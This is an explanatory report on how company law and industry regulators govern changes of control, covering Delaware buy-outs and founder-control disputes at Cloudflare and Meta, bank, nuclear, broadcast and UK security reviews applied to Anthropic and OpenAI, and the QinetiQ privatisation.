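That ruling did not settle how shareholders can stop a bad deal in time. They have usually investigated first and sued after the deal closed, when it may be too late to undo it. *Delaware’s Revised DGCL § 144* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) points out that shareholders who sue earlier for an injunction usually have to post a bond, which some cannot afford.

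### A management buy-out, step by step

Suppose the founder and chief executive of a listed software company owns 40 million of its 100 million shares. The founder wants to take the company private with the help of a private equity firm. The founder will keep their shares, and the buyers will pay $10 each for the other 60 million. Because the founder has more than a third of the votes and is chief executive, they count as a controlling shareholder, so this deal needs both protections.

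1. The founder tells the board about the plan and takes no part in the company's side of the negotiations.
2. The board appoints a committee of disinterested directors, which hires its own bankers and lawyers.
3. The committee negotiates the price and can look for other buyers. It can also refuse to sell, which would end the matter.
4. The buyers and the company publish the disclosures that federal law requires.
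5. The shareholders vote. The merger needs more than 50 million votes, of which the founder already has 40 million. If holders of 45 million of the other shares vote, more than 22.5 million of those must also be in favour.
6. The deal closes. Shareholders who voted against it can ask a court to determine the value of their shares, and others may sue over the process.

Without the separate vote in the fifth step, the founder would need support from holders of only about 10 million other shares.

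Rule 13e-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) governs the disclosures in the fourth step. It applies when a company or its insiders buy out other shareholders in a deal that takes the shares off the public market. The buyers must explain why they want the deal, what alternatives they considered, and whether they believe it is fair to the outside shareholders. They must also disclose outside valuations and send shareholders the information at least 20 days before the vote. The SEC can demand fuller answers, but it does not approve the price.

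If the managers owned 1% of the company instead of 40%, approval by disinterested directors or by the other shareholders would be enough, even though the managers might know just as much about the company's prospects. *What Newly Amended DGCL §144 Says (and Does Not Say)* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) describes a hypothetical founder who owns 28% of a company and has left its management, but controls it in practice through old relationships. This founder has too few votes to be a controlling shareholder under the statute, and so does not qualify for the statute's protection for controlling shareholders.

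The buy-out of KnowBe4, a cybersecurity training company, resembled the example. Its founder, Stu Sjouwerman, kept his shares when the private equity firm Vista bought the company, and the board used both a committee and a vote of the other shareholders. The Court of Chancery dismissed a lawsuit over the deal, according to *Delaware Chancery Dismisses KnowBe4 Take-Private Challenge* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

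The sale of Whole Earth Brands shows how these protections can fail. A company controlled by the investor Martin Franklin bought it for $4.875 a share. In August 2026 the court let claims against two defendants continue because, at that early stage, the board appeared to have been grossly negligent and the shareholders appeared to have voted without all the relevant facts, according to LAW.co's *Seetal Dodiya v. Michael E. Franklin* (2026).

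### When a trust buys for the employees

Managers who buy a company want a low price. When an employee stock ownership plan buys it, the owners and managers are often the sellers and want a high price, which is paid by a trust that holds their employees' retirement savings. Federal pension law therefore forbids the trustee to pay more than fair market value. A private company has no market price, so the trustee must determine the value in good faith, usually with the help of an independent appraiser.

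If the trust pays $120 million for shares worth $100 million, the trustee can be personally liable for the $20 million difference. Employees or the US Department of Labor can sue to recover it for the plan.

The US Supreme Court held in 2014 that the benefits a trustee must protect are financial, such as retirement income. So a trustee could not accept a large loss for the plan just because doing so would make the public safer.

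### Cloudflare's plan to preserve founder control

Cloudflare, which helps websites load quickly and resist attacks, went public in 2019. Co-founders Matthew Prince and Michelle Zatlyn held shares with ten votes each. According to National Law Review's *In re Cloudflare*, their combined voting power peaked at 60% in 2021 and had fallen to 50.3% by June 2026. If the founders had kept selling shares and the company had kept issuing them at the usual rate, they would have lost their majority by December.

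The company proposed to split each founder's ten-vote share into three parts.

| | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|
| Before: one Class B share | 10 | Full |
| After: one Class A share | 1 | About half |
| After: one preferred share | 9 | Almost none |
| After: one Class C share | 0 | About half |

A founder who sold a share under the old arrangement gave up all ten votes, but under the new one could sell the Class C share without losing any votes, or both the Class C and Class A shares and lose only one. Two shareholders who sued in June claimed that the founders could cut their stake to as little as 2% and keep control, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cloudflare’s Restructuring Draws Legal Challenges From Investors* (2026). Cloudflare replied that the plan was a fair way to keep its longtime leaders engaged, as Rutz reported in *Cloudflare Investors Seek Block On Founder Control Plan*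 (2026).

The founders had enough votes to pass the plan alone. It received less than a fifth of the other shareholders' votes, so the company could not rely on their approval for legal protection. It had to rely on its committee of three directors, which had met 18 times over six months and kept hundreds of pages of minutes and presentations.

The committee's private conduct was less impressive. Members, the founders and the founders' allies all messaged on Signal, with some messages set to delete after a day. After Prince said he "loved" one structure, the committee pursued no other. One member used an AI chatbot to research the benefits of founder control but not the drawbacks. At a dinner in Lisbon, a member told Prince without permission that the committee would come around to the founders' position. When the committee's next proposal fell short, Prince sent angry texts and threatened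 to resign.

On 16 October 2026 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Court of Chancery blocked the plan until the case could be decided. He accepted that the committee members were disinterested, although one had spent Thanksgiving with Prince and another had taught both founders. But he found a reasonable probability that the committee had not acted in good faith. He ruled before a full trial because nobody could reverse the plan once it took effect.

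Tian and Jeffrey Sonnenfeld (2026) argue in *Cloudflare’s appeal won’t fix what’s broken in Delaware’s Chancery Court* that the ruling makes Senate Bill 21 largely ineffective. In earlier cases, bad faith had meant deliberately neglecting a duty, and they say Signal messages and a chief executive's hot temper fall far short of that. Sonnenfeld appears to be the professor whom Cloudflare's committee hired as an expert, knowing that he favoured founder control, so the article is not neutral.

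Directors can sincerely believe that keeping a founder is good for a company, and may give the founder most of what the founder wants without meaning to betray anyone. The conversation in Lisbon is stronger evidence against the committee than the use of Signal, because a negotiator who tells the other side it will win has nearly stopped negotiating.

Laster allowed an immediate appeal. According to Mayer Brown's *Cloudflare* (2026), the questions for the Delaware Supreme Court are whether the old test of good faith still applies and whether judges should assess the directors individually or as a group. Cloudflare asked the court to revive its plan by 19 November, according to Cedar News' *Cloudflare Asks Top Delaware Court to Revive Stock Restructuring* (2026).

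The case also shows how important access to private messages is. Senate Bill 21 limited the records that shareholders can usually inspect before they sue, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board presentations. Cloudflare's formal documents made its committee look careful. The damaging messages came out because shareholders sued before the plan took effect and the court ordered a fast exchange of evidence.

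### Meta's non-voting shares

On 21 October 2026, five days after the Cloudflare ruling, Meta announced a similar plan. Shareholders would receive one new non-voting Class C share for every share they held. Mark Zuckerberg, who has about 61% of the votes, could then sell up to half of his stake and keep his voting power, according to Mint's *Meta suspends plan to issue new shares to Mark Zuckerberg*.

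He could not do that under the existing arrangement. Nearly all his votes come from shares that carry ten votes each and become ordinary one-vote shares when he sells them. If he sold half his stake today, his share of the votes would fall from 61% to roughly 42%.

Meta defends the plan as a way to pay for AI. Its internal forecasts suggest that it may need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, and non-voting shares would let it do so without weakening Zuckerberg's control. But Zuckerberg would also benefit personally. Fakti.bg's *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg’s Billion-Dollar Scheme* reports that he could immediately sell a fifth of his new shares, for nearly $24 billion according to estimates in the lawsuits.

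Shareholders filed ten lawsuits, led by the California teachers' pension fund CalSTRS and the Danish pension company PFA. They claim the directors gave in to pressure from Zuckerberg. In November Meta agreed not to issue the Class C shares while the case continues, which also delays a planned $60 billion share sale. The trial starts on 19 April 2027, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*. Meta dropped a similar plan in 2017, shortly before Zuckerberg was due to testify in court.

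Legal 500 expects Meta to do better than Cloudflare because Zuckerberg already has a secure majority. Cloudflare's founders, by contrast, were months from losing theirs. But both plans would let founders sell a large part of their stake and keep control they would otherwise lose, so Meta may still need to show that its directors bargained independently.

### Control before and after a listing

Investors who buy shares in a listing can refuse the founders' terms or offer less, but existing shareholders have no such choice when a company changes the rules. Cloudflare's shareholders could expect the founders to lose their majority as they sold shares, and the plan would have removed that prospect.

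Founders can regain control after a listing without any new class of shares if the company buys back shares from other holders. According to Bloomberg Law's *GitLab Founder, Board Hit With Investor Suit Over Stock Buybacks* (2026), a shareholder claims that GitLab's co-founder Sytse Sijbrandij pushed the software company into a $400 million share buyback to restore his majority. If a founder has 49 of a company's 100 votes and the company buys back shares carrying 3 of the others, the founder then has 49 of 97 votes, or 50.5%, without paying anything.

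Anthropic's public shareholders bought on terms that already included the founder share, and Delaware normally lets shareholders sue on a company's behalf only over events that happened while they owned shares. Earlier private investors were more like Cloudflare's shareholders, because the change reduced the weight of their existing votes.

Before the listing, Anthropic's seven founders held about a quarter of the Class A stock. If their voting power matched that share, it was below the one-third threshold, and the company could have relied on approval by disinterested directors or by the other shareholders. Now that the founders have a majority of the general votes, Delaware law would probably treat Founder LLC as a controlling shareholder. If the founders asked for more power, the directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust could form a committee to consider the request. These directors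 would be harder to pressure than the members of Cloudflare's committee, because the founders cannot vote them out.

### Moves to Texas and Nevada

A company can also move to a state whose law suits its controller better. Insurance Journal's *Meta Investors Settlement With Zuckerberg Takes Heat Off Delaware* (2025) lists Dropbox and Roblox among the large companies that left Delaware in the preceding year, after Elon Musk urged companies to go. Critics say the state's courts are biased against founders. The departures were a large part of the reason for Senate Bill 21, since Delaware earns much of its revenue from the companies registered there.

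A controlling shareholder benefits when a company moves to a state where shareholders find it harder to sue. When companies controlled by Gregory Maffei planned to move to Nevada, the Court of Chancery thought this benefit could trigger the entire fairness test. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision because, on the facts alleged, it found no material benefit that other shareholders did not share (Morris James, 2026).

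The ruling makes it easier for founders to move their companies out of Delaware before a dispute arises. They can gain protection from lawsuits, such as the 3% threshold in SpaceX's Texas rules. After the Cloudflare decision, Atlas Energy Solutions asked its shareholders to approve a move to Texas, citing the risk of lawsuits and a $250,000 tax. Delaware therefore has to weigh stronger protection for shareholders against the risk that companies will leave. At Anthropic, the directors chosen by the Trust could stop such a move.

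### When the owner is a charity

The owners of an ordinary company may sell it cheaply if they all agree, but a charity's directors may not sell its assets cheaply, because those assets must keep serving its charitable purpose. If a charity sells a business, it should receive a fair price and spend the money on that purpose. Insiders can take reasonable pay but cannot share in the charity's profits as owners would.

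Suppose a charity sells its president an asset worth $50 million for $30 million. Federal tax law treats the $20 million difference as an excess benefit. The president must return it with interest and pay a tax of 25%, or $5 million. A president who does not return the $20 million in time owes a further tax of 200%, or $40 million.

State attorneys general enforce a charity's purpose on the public's behalf. They can investigate a sale, object to it and ask a court to stop it. In California, a charity must notify the attorney general at least 20 days before it disposes of substantially all its assets. Members of the public usually cannot sue, and donors often cannot either, so much of the enforcement depends on the attorney general's staff and expertise.

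A fair price may not be enough when control itself serves a charity's purpose. A charity created to make AI safe could sell control of an AI company for its full value and then find that it can't get the same influence by making grants. Attorneys general can consider this, and in OpenAI's case they insisted on conditions about safety as well as money. They could do this because OpenAI began as a charity. Anthropic did not, so no attorney general had the same grounds to review its founder share.

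### Are the new controllers fit to run the company?

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, sued to make directors consider harm beyond their own company. He argued that most of Meta's shareholders also own stock in many other businesses, so they lose money if Meta damages public health or the rule of law. Mondaq's *Court Dismisses Stockholder Suit Against Meta* reports that the Court of Chancery dismissed the case in April 2024. Judge Laster, who later blocked Cloudflare's plan, held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company. Even if McRitchie had won, directors would have had a duty to protect investors' other holdings, not the public.

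Prince's angry texts mattered in the Cloudflare case because they suggested that he had pressured the committee. The judge had no reason to decide whether his temper made him a poor choice to control a company that much of the internet relies on.

Suppose a group of managers wants to buy an AI company and close its safety team. If they pay a full price, disclose the plan and win the support of an independent committee and the other shareholders, they will probably meet Delaware's requirements. A group that is more careful about safety but pays too little could lose in court. The directors of a public benefit corporation may prefer the more careful group, but people whom an unsafe model might harm cannot sue if the directors don't. No one in the managers' buy-out needs a licence to control a developer of powerful AI, although they might need one to buy a bank or a nuclear power plant.

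## How do other sensitive industries regulate a change of control?

In the United States, managers need a federal agency's consent to buy the bank, nuclear plant or television station they run. Company law is mainly concerned with fairness to the other owners, but these rules are meant to ensure that the new controller is acceptable to the public, so offering a generous price does not help an unsuitable buyer. The United Kingdom requires similar consent for takeovers of AI companies. The main AI laws in America and Europe do not, though New York will soon require the largest developers to disclose some of their owners.

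### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear plants. Its rule *Transfer of licenses* (eCFR) forbids anyone to transfer a licence "directly or indirectly, through transfer of control" without the NRC's written consent.

In a direct transfer, a new company takes over the reactor licence, usually because it has bought the plant. In an indirect transfer, the same company keeps the licence but comes under new control. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor License Transfers* gives the example of a new holding company above the existing owner. Indirect transfers are more common and generally result from mergers high up in a corporate group.

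The rule has no exemption for insiders. If the managers of a power company buy all its shares, they need consent because control passes to them, even though the company still holds the licence and the same people still run the reactor.

The NRC has to find that the new owner is qualified, based on its technical expertise and its ability to pay for running the plant and eventually dismantling it. Under NRC guidance, expertise is generally not an issue in an indirect transfer because the licence holder stays the same, so managers buying the company would have little trouble with the technical review. The financial review could be harder, especially if they had borrowed heavily for the purchase.

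Under the hearing rules in the eCFR, the NRC must also publish a notice of each application, and opponents can ask for a hearing.

### Banks

The Change in Bank Control Act requires a buyer to give a bank's federal regulator 60 days' written notice. The regulator can extend that period, and the buyer can go ahead if the regulator has not objected by the time it ends. Carothers explains in *Be Mindful of Change in Bank Control Act Compliance* that the Federal Reserve is the regulator for a company that owns banks. For a bank with no such parent, the regulator is one of three agencies.

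Anyone with 25% of any class of a bank's voting shares has control of the bank. At 10%, the regulator presumes control if the bank has registered its shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission, as listed banks do, or if nobody else holds more of that class (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023). The buyer can try to rebut the presumption.

People who act together count as one buyer. Suppose four managers of a listed bank own 2% each, and agree to buy another 1% each and vote as a group. Together they would own 12% and would have to give notice, even though none of them would own more than 3%. Regulators also presume that close relatives act together, and the eCFR definition of immediate family includes brothers and sisters.

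A bank regulator can refuse a buyer even if every shareholder wants to sell. It can do so because of the buyer's finances, competence, experience or integrity, or because of the managers they propose to appoint. Individuals have to disclose their assets, debts and income, and the Federal Reserve can demand up to five years of financial data.

Employee plans have no general exemption from bank change-of-control rules. An employee stock ownership plan that crosses a notice threshold has to give notice like any other buyer, and one with 25% of the votes may have to register as a bank holding company, which brings continuing supervision. The trustee's fitness matters because the trustee usually casts the plan's votes.

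Companies that buy banks come under a separate law, the Bank Holding Company Act, which defines control more broadly. Under the definition in the Federal Register's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2019), a company controls a bank if it holds at least 25% of any class of voting securities, controls the election of most of the directors "in any manner", or has a controlling influence over the bank in some other way.

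### Defence contractors

A company that does classified work for the Pentagon needs a facility clearance, which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversees. The company must report changes in its ownership and key managers. Its most senior executive, the chair of its board and its security officers need personal clearances at the same level as the company's.

The agency does not approve a purchase by American managers in advance, but it can suspend or withdraw the company's clearance afterwards, and the company could then lose its contracts. If the buyer is foreign, the contractor must tell the agency when negotiations begin, and may have to appoint cleared Americans to keep classified information from the new owner.

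A management buy-out is one of the easiest changes of ownership under these rules, because most of the buyers already hold clearances. Borrowing from a foreign lender could still cause problems, because the agency counts foreign debt as a possible source of influence.

### Broadcasters

Under section 310(d) of the Communications Act, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consent before anyone transfers a broadcasting licence or control of the company that holds it. The FCC must first find that the transfer would serve the public interest. It may not reject a buyer because it would prefer a different one.

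The FCC treats formal transfers of control differently from substantial ones. If a founder moves an 80% stake in a station into a company the founder wholly owns, the transfer is formal because the founder keeps control. The application is short, and opponents do not get the usual period to object. If the founder instead sells the stake to the station's managers, the transfer is substantial, and the FCC must publish a notice and wait at least 30 days before approving it.

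A holder of more than half the votes normally controls a broadcast station, but someone with fewer votes can also control it by deciding its programmes, staffing and finances. If managers have made those decisions for years while answering to a board that other people elected, they have a weak argument that buying the station changes little.

### The UK's National Security and Investment Act

The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 has applied since January 2022 to 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including AI. It covers British buyers as well as foreign ones. According to Mondaq's *The National Security And Investment Act 2021*, a buyer needs approval before its shares or votes rise above 25% or 50%, or reach 75%. It also needs approval if it gains enough votes to pass or block any class of shareholder resolution.

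Suppose a British founder owns 20% of an AI company and wants to buy another 10%. The founder needs approval because the purchase would raise the stake above the 25% threshold. A later purchase that raised it to 45% would normally need no further approval, but one that raised it above 50% would.

The government can also review smaller purchases that give the buyer "material influence" over a company's policy, for example through board seats. It can review purchases of assets too, including some intellectual property, so managers who bought an AI model instead of the company that made it could still face a review.

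Officials have 30 working days after they accept a notice to clear the deal or call it in. In 2025–26 they took a median of 11 working days to accept a mandatory notice. A full assessment takes another 30 working days, and the government can add 45 more. A deal completed without approval is void, and the buyer risks a fine of up to £10 million or 5% of its global turnover, whichever is greater. The buyer's officers can go to prison for up to five years.

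A minister decides whether the deal threatens national security, which the Act does not define. Officials consider what the company does, who the buyer is and how much control the buyer would gain. This test is narrower than the one for a bank's buyer. A patriotic buyer with a poor record on AI safety might well pass, unless ministers regarded unsafe AI as a national security threat in itself.

Most buyers pass the review. Officials reviewed 1,220 notices in 2025–26 and called in 54 of those deals, according to Mondaq's *More Screenings, But Fewer Interventions*. The government issued nine final orders that year. Eight attached conditions and one blocked the deal. Buyers with links to China accounted for a small proportion of the notices but around a third of the call-ins and final orders. Domestic managers would have to notify the government but would probably be approved.

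The UK government plans to narrow the AI category. Its consultation response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), promises to focus on companies that create or modify AI systems and to exclude most of those that only use them. Developers of powerful models would still be covered.

Reorganisations inside a corporate group still need approval. If a parent moves an AI business from one wholly owned subsidiary to another, the second subsidiary has acquired the business, even though the ultimate owner is the same. The law firm Travers Smith says the government considers such moves low risk and intends to exempt some of them. Cripps, another law firm, does not expect a blanket exemption (*Why that group restructuring might not be as straightforward as you think*). As of September 2026 the government had confirmed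 an exemption for "genuine" reorganisations within a group, but it was not yet in force.

That exemption probably will not help insiders who take control, because a genuine internal reorganisation leaves the same people in control. A merger between two companies controlled by the same founder, such as SpaceX and xAI, could be a harder case. Control did not change hands, but the deal was a real sale for each company's other shareholders. How the UK would treat such a merger may depend on how the exemption defines a group.

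### Foreign-investment review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews deals that could give a foreign person control of an American business. It also reviews some smaller foreign investments in companies with sensitive technology or data. A review lasts up to 45 days, and an investigation normally adds up to 45 more, after which the president can block the deal. The United States has no equivalent process for domestic buyers of AI companies.

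This review does not apply when American managers buy an AI company with American money. It could apply if a partner or manager is foreign. Anyone who is not a US national counts as a foreign person, even after years of living and working in California.

Canada's review is also limited to foreigners. According to Mondaq's *Foreign Investment Law & National Security*, the review can cover any investment by a non-Canadian, however small, and most corporate reorganisations. Canadian managers who bought the company they run would not face it.

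The Netherlands screens Dutch buyers as well as foreign ones. In October 2026, its government added AI to the technologies its screening law treats as highly sensitive, effective 1 January 2027, according to Jones Day's *Dutch FDI Screening Expands To Six New Technologies On January 1, 2027* (2026). Buyers must notify the government when they acquire "significant influence" over a company working with these technologies. A 10% stake or the right to appoint one director may be enough, according to Legal 500's *Expansion Of The Vifo Act* (2026).

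### State special shares

A government can also hold a special share in a company, often called a golden share. The US government obtained one in US Steel in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, to shift production or jobs abroad, or to close certain plants early. The government can also appoint a director. In September 2025 the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel slabs at a plant in Illinois, reportedly after the Trump administration threatened to use the share.

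The US Steel share is mainly about plants and jobs, so it would do little to stop managers from taking over the company. A government could instead hold a share that requires its consent to any new controller. It could do this at a single company without passing a new licensing law, but it could also refuse consent for political reasons and would not have to publish a standard for deciding. Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration over guardrails suggests why an AI company might regret issuing such a share.

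| Regime | Trigger | Test | Who decides | Timing | Does it cover insiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Direct or indirect transfer of control | Technical and financial qualifications | NRC | Written consent first | Yes |
| US banks | 25% of any voting class, sometimes 10% | Finances, competence, experience, integrity | The bank's federal regulator | 60 days' notice, extendable | Yes, including employee plans |
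| US defence contractors | New owners or key managers | Personal clearances, foreign influence | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Report the change; no advance approval of American buyers | Yes, but most already have clearances |
| US broadcasters | Transfer of a licence or of control | Public interest | FCC | Consent first; at least 30 days if substantial | Yes, with a short process if control stays put |
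| UK security review | Above 25%, above 50%, or 75% | National security | A minister | 30 working days, longer if called in | Yes |
| US foreign-investment review | Foreign control, and some smaller stakes | National security | CFIUS and the president | 45 days, then up to 45 more | Only with a foreign participant |
| State special share | Whatever the share lists | Usually the government's discretion | The government | Consent first | Depends on the terms |

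### Would these rules have caught Anthropic's founder share?

Most of these industries' rules would have covered the transfer of control at Anthropic. *Form S-1* (2026), the company's prospectus, describes a share that took Founder LLC from no votes to more than half, which would have crossed the UK's 25% and 50% thresholds at once. Founder LLC would also have held 100% of a voting class, well above the 25% threshold in the banking rules. The FCC would probably have called the transfer substantial, because the founders did not have a majority before.

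According to figures in Financial Express, no founder's ordinary shares crossed any threshold alone, but the seven founders together held about a quarter of Anthropic's Class A stock. If Anthropic had been a bank, an agreement to vote that stock together would have required notice even without the founder share. Regulators would also have presumed that Dario and Daniela Amodei were acting together because they are siblings.

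But the founders would probably have won approval. The NRC would have found the same people running the same operation, and British officials would have been looking mainly for a hostile state behind the buyer. A bank regulator would have examined the founders' competence and integrity, and they would have had a good record to show. Regulation might have been more useful later, when successors joined Founder LLC. Bank regulators would probably insist on vetting them, so a confidential list of names would not be enough.

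The Long-Term Benefit Trust would be easier for a regulator to miss. The UK's percentages are based on shares and general votes, but the Trust can choose directors without a large shareholding or general votes. It might have avoided a mandatory notice, though the government could still have called the case in for material influence. The Trust fits much better under the banking test for companies, which covers control over the election of most directors, and the Dutch test, which covers the right to appoint even one.

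Control of Anthropic could also change without a buyer. If Founder LLC has too few founders for 90 days, another 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the founder share without payment, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Class A shareholders would then decide general matters. A rule that applies only when a buyer crosses a threshold might not cover such a change.

The UK's rules may have applied to Anthropic. They cover overseas companies that carry on a listed activity in the UK. Anthropic and OpenAI both have offices in London, and whether the rules cover them depends on what their staff do there. Notices are confidential and the government publishes only final orders, so the public cannot tell whether either company filed a notice.

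### Would they have caught OpenAI's restructuring?

No insider at OpenAI is known to have gained a large block of votes in October 2025, and the employees who held shares had no agreement to vote together. The British and banking thresholds would instead have applied to Microsoft, an outsider with a stake of roughly 27%. On a strict reading, they would also have applied to the OpenAI Foundation, which took 26% of a newly formed company, even though it was giving up power overall.

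The FCC's distinction would have led to a better argument. OpenAI could have called the change formal because the charity still chose the directors. Its critics could have replied that the charity no longer managed the business or governed AGI. If the FCC had accepted OpenAI's view, the critics would have lost their usual chance to object. The NRC's rule avoids this problem when a new company takes over the licence, because that transfer needs consent no matter who is in control.

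The staff revolt of November 2023 would not have triggered any of the percentage tests, because no shares changed hands. The defence rules would have required a report about the new directors. Broadcasting rules might have required the FCC's consent, since the FCC has treated the replacement of most of a nonprofit licence holder's board as a transfer of control, but refusing consent would not have stopped the staff from leaving.

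### What do AI laws require?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It does not require them to give notice of a new owner or seek approval for one. If new controllers materially changed the safety framework, the company would have to publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days, but the public might still not learn who the new controllers were.

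New York's RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, but it adds a rule about ownership. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer will need a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state from 1 January 2027. A private company must list everyone who owns 5% or more, as well as anyone who did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company need only list owners of 50% or more. The developer must file again every two years, or sooner if ownership of a model changes or the reported details change materially.

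OpenAI, which is private, would have to name the Foundation and Microsoft. It would probably not have to name many employees, since few can own as much as 5%. Anthropic listed its shares six weeks before the law takes effect, so the looser rule applies. None of its founders owns close to half of the company. Founder LLC has the votes but no claim on profits, and the section does not specify whether votes alone count as an ownership interest. If they do not, Anthropic's statement could be complete and accurate without naming any owner.

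The rule is looser because federal securities law already makes listed companies disclose their large shareholders. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, describes Founder LLC in detail. The gap matters more to a state official who relies on New York's filings to learn when control has changed.

The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, on top of any unpaid fees. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, or roughly $1,000 a second.

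New York cannot use the statement to reject an owner. But the office that receives it is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which already decides who may control New York banks. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can make rules, and the law lets it decide what else the statement must contain. For example, the office could ask about special voting shares without a new law.

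The European Union's AI Act requires companies to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They must also assess that risk and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice adds detail, including who within a company is responsible for managing the risk. These duties stay with the company when control changes, but neither the Act nor the code requires new controllers to get approval or to show beforehand that they will carry out the duties.

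OpenAI has stricter obligations than any of these laws impose, because it began as a charity. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026) counts 20 concessions in OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware. California gets notice of a change of control, and the Delaware Department of Justice gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

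## What happened when insiders took over public or charitable bodies doing sensitive work?

Governments and charities have sold defence laboratories, a vaccine factory and health plans to groups that included the people running them. Some insiders made very large gains, usually because the seller had relied on their advice or accepted their valuation. Sellers who kept shares did much better than those who took only cash. The sensitive work generally continued, but the American military came to depend on a vaccine maker that for years could not ship newly made vaccine.

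### QinetiQ's managers and their 200-fold return

Britain's Defence Evaluation and Research Agency (DERA) tested weapons and advised the Ministry of Defence on what to buy. The ministry cut its research budget by more than 40% in real terms between 1992 and 1998. To cope, DERA's managers recommended in 1997 either passing the agency's work to academic laboratories or bringing in private investors, and pointed out that only private investment would raise much money. According to the *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-Fourth Report*, by the MPs who scrutinise government spending, the managers did not highlight that they might profit from private investment themselves. The ministry accepted their recommendation without checking it independently.

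The ministry kept about a quarter of DERA's staff, including those who did the most sensitive work, in the public sector. It turned the rest into a company called QinetiQ. In February 2003 it sold 33.8% of QinetiQ to Carlyle, an American private equity firm, and 3.7% to managers and staff.

The National Audit Office's *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007) found that competition for the stake was weak. Seven early bids valued the business at between £450 million and £600 million, but only two firms made final bids that met the Ministry of Defence's terms. The ministry chose Carlyle, whose bid valued the business at £374 million, before settling QinetiQ's most important contract, a 25-year deal to run military test ranges. Carlyle then negotiated the valuation down to £319 million.

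The ministry also had a weak incentive to get a better price. It had agreed with the Treasury to keep the first £250 million from the sale and hand over anything above that. The Treasury would credit the ministry with the £250 million even if the sale was delayed, but only until the end of March 2003.

QinetiQ's managers helped assess the bids while discussing their own rewards with Carlyle, one of the bidders. Carlyle first offered to set aside 10% of the shares for managers and staff. Sir John Chisholm, QinetiQ's chief executive, wrote to the ministry that this was too low, and the chief financial officer discussed it with Carlyle before the final bids. Carlyle's revised offer set aside up to 20%. Chisholm then proposed how many shares each senior manager, including himself, could buy, and the ministry did not ask the board's pay committee to review his proposal.

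QinetiQ's managers got better terms for themselves from a buyer whose bid they were judging, though their influence over their rewards may not have decided which bidder won. The other finalist, Permira, also offered 10% to staff, but it valued the company at less than Carlyle did and attached more conditions.

QinetiQ listed on the London Stock Exchange in February 2006, three years after the sale. Figures from the Public Accounts Committee show what each group's shares were worth by then.

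| Holder | Invested (£ million) | Value at the listing (£ million) | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 managers | 0.54 | 107 | 200 |
| Next group of 245 managers | 0.45 | 65 | 145 |
| Other staff who invested | 4.6 | 41 | 9 |
| Ministry of Defence | 78 | 690 | 9 |
| Carlyle | 42 | 374 | 9 |

The senior managers' multiple was so much higher mainly because they bought only ordinary shares, while the ministry, Carlyle and other staff put most of their money into preference shares. The preference shares paid a fixed 9% a year, and the ordinary shares received whatever was left. Suppose a company has £90 of preference shares and £10 of ordinary shares, and is worth £900 after three years. The preference shares are owed about £117, so the ordinary shares are worth £783, or 78 times what their holders paid. Someone who bought both kinds in that 90:10 proportion has nine times what they paid.

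QinetiQ's scheme increased the managers' share further once the company's equity had grown more than threefold, and again once it had grown more than fourfold. Each increase reduced all other shareholders' stakes.

The managers were taking a risk, as Chisholm told MPs (Public Accounts Committee, *Select Committee on Public Accounts Minutes of Evidence*, 2007). They would have lost their whole investment if the equity had grown by less than 20% by the time of the listing. But the ten managers had invested an average of about £54,000 each, and the company was about to sign a contract expected to bring in £5.6 billion over 25 years.

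The ministry had approved the scheme after modelling only a few outcomes. In the best of them, QinetiQ's equity grew fivefold and Chisholm made £10 million. The equity actually grew more than tenfold, from £125 million to £1.3 billion, although £150 million of that was new money the company had raised. The ministry took no specialist advice on the scheme because it thought Carlyle's interests matched its own. Both wanted QinetiQ to become more valuable, but Carlyle had no reason to object to former civil servants becoming very rich if it also made a large profit.

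### Did the public lose out?

The Public Accounts Committee calculated that the ministry could have received about £90 million more. Most of the difference was due to the incentive scheme. If managers and staff had been allotted 10% of the shares rather than 20%, the ministry's stake would have been worth £76 million more at the listing. The MPs also objected that managers were rewarded for a rise in the whole market, which had gone up by 80% since the sale to Carlyle.

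The Ministry of Defence (2008) called the £90 million figure "pure speculation", and Shifrin (2008), in *Government responds to Qinetiq furore*, quotes the government's argument that changing one term could have reduced the value of others. This is reasonable, since managers with half as many shares might not have worked as hard, and Carlyle might have offered less. Still, the top ten managers would have gained about £5 million each on average instead of more than £10 million, and it is hard to believe that they would have worked much less hard for that. The National Audit Office concluded that their returns were more than was needed to motivate them.

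Even so, taxpayers did well. By October 2007 the ministry had received £576 million after costs and still held shares worth £235 million. The ministry got most of the gain because it had sold only a minority of QinetiQ in 2003, when markets were poor and the company had little commercial record. Butler (2008), in *Not a scandal but a textbook success*, called the criticism financially naive. QinetiQ's operating profit more than tripled between 2003 and 2006, helped by several American acquisitions.

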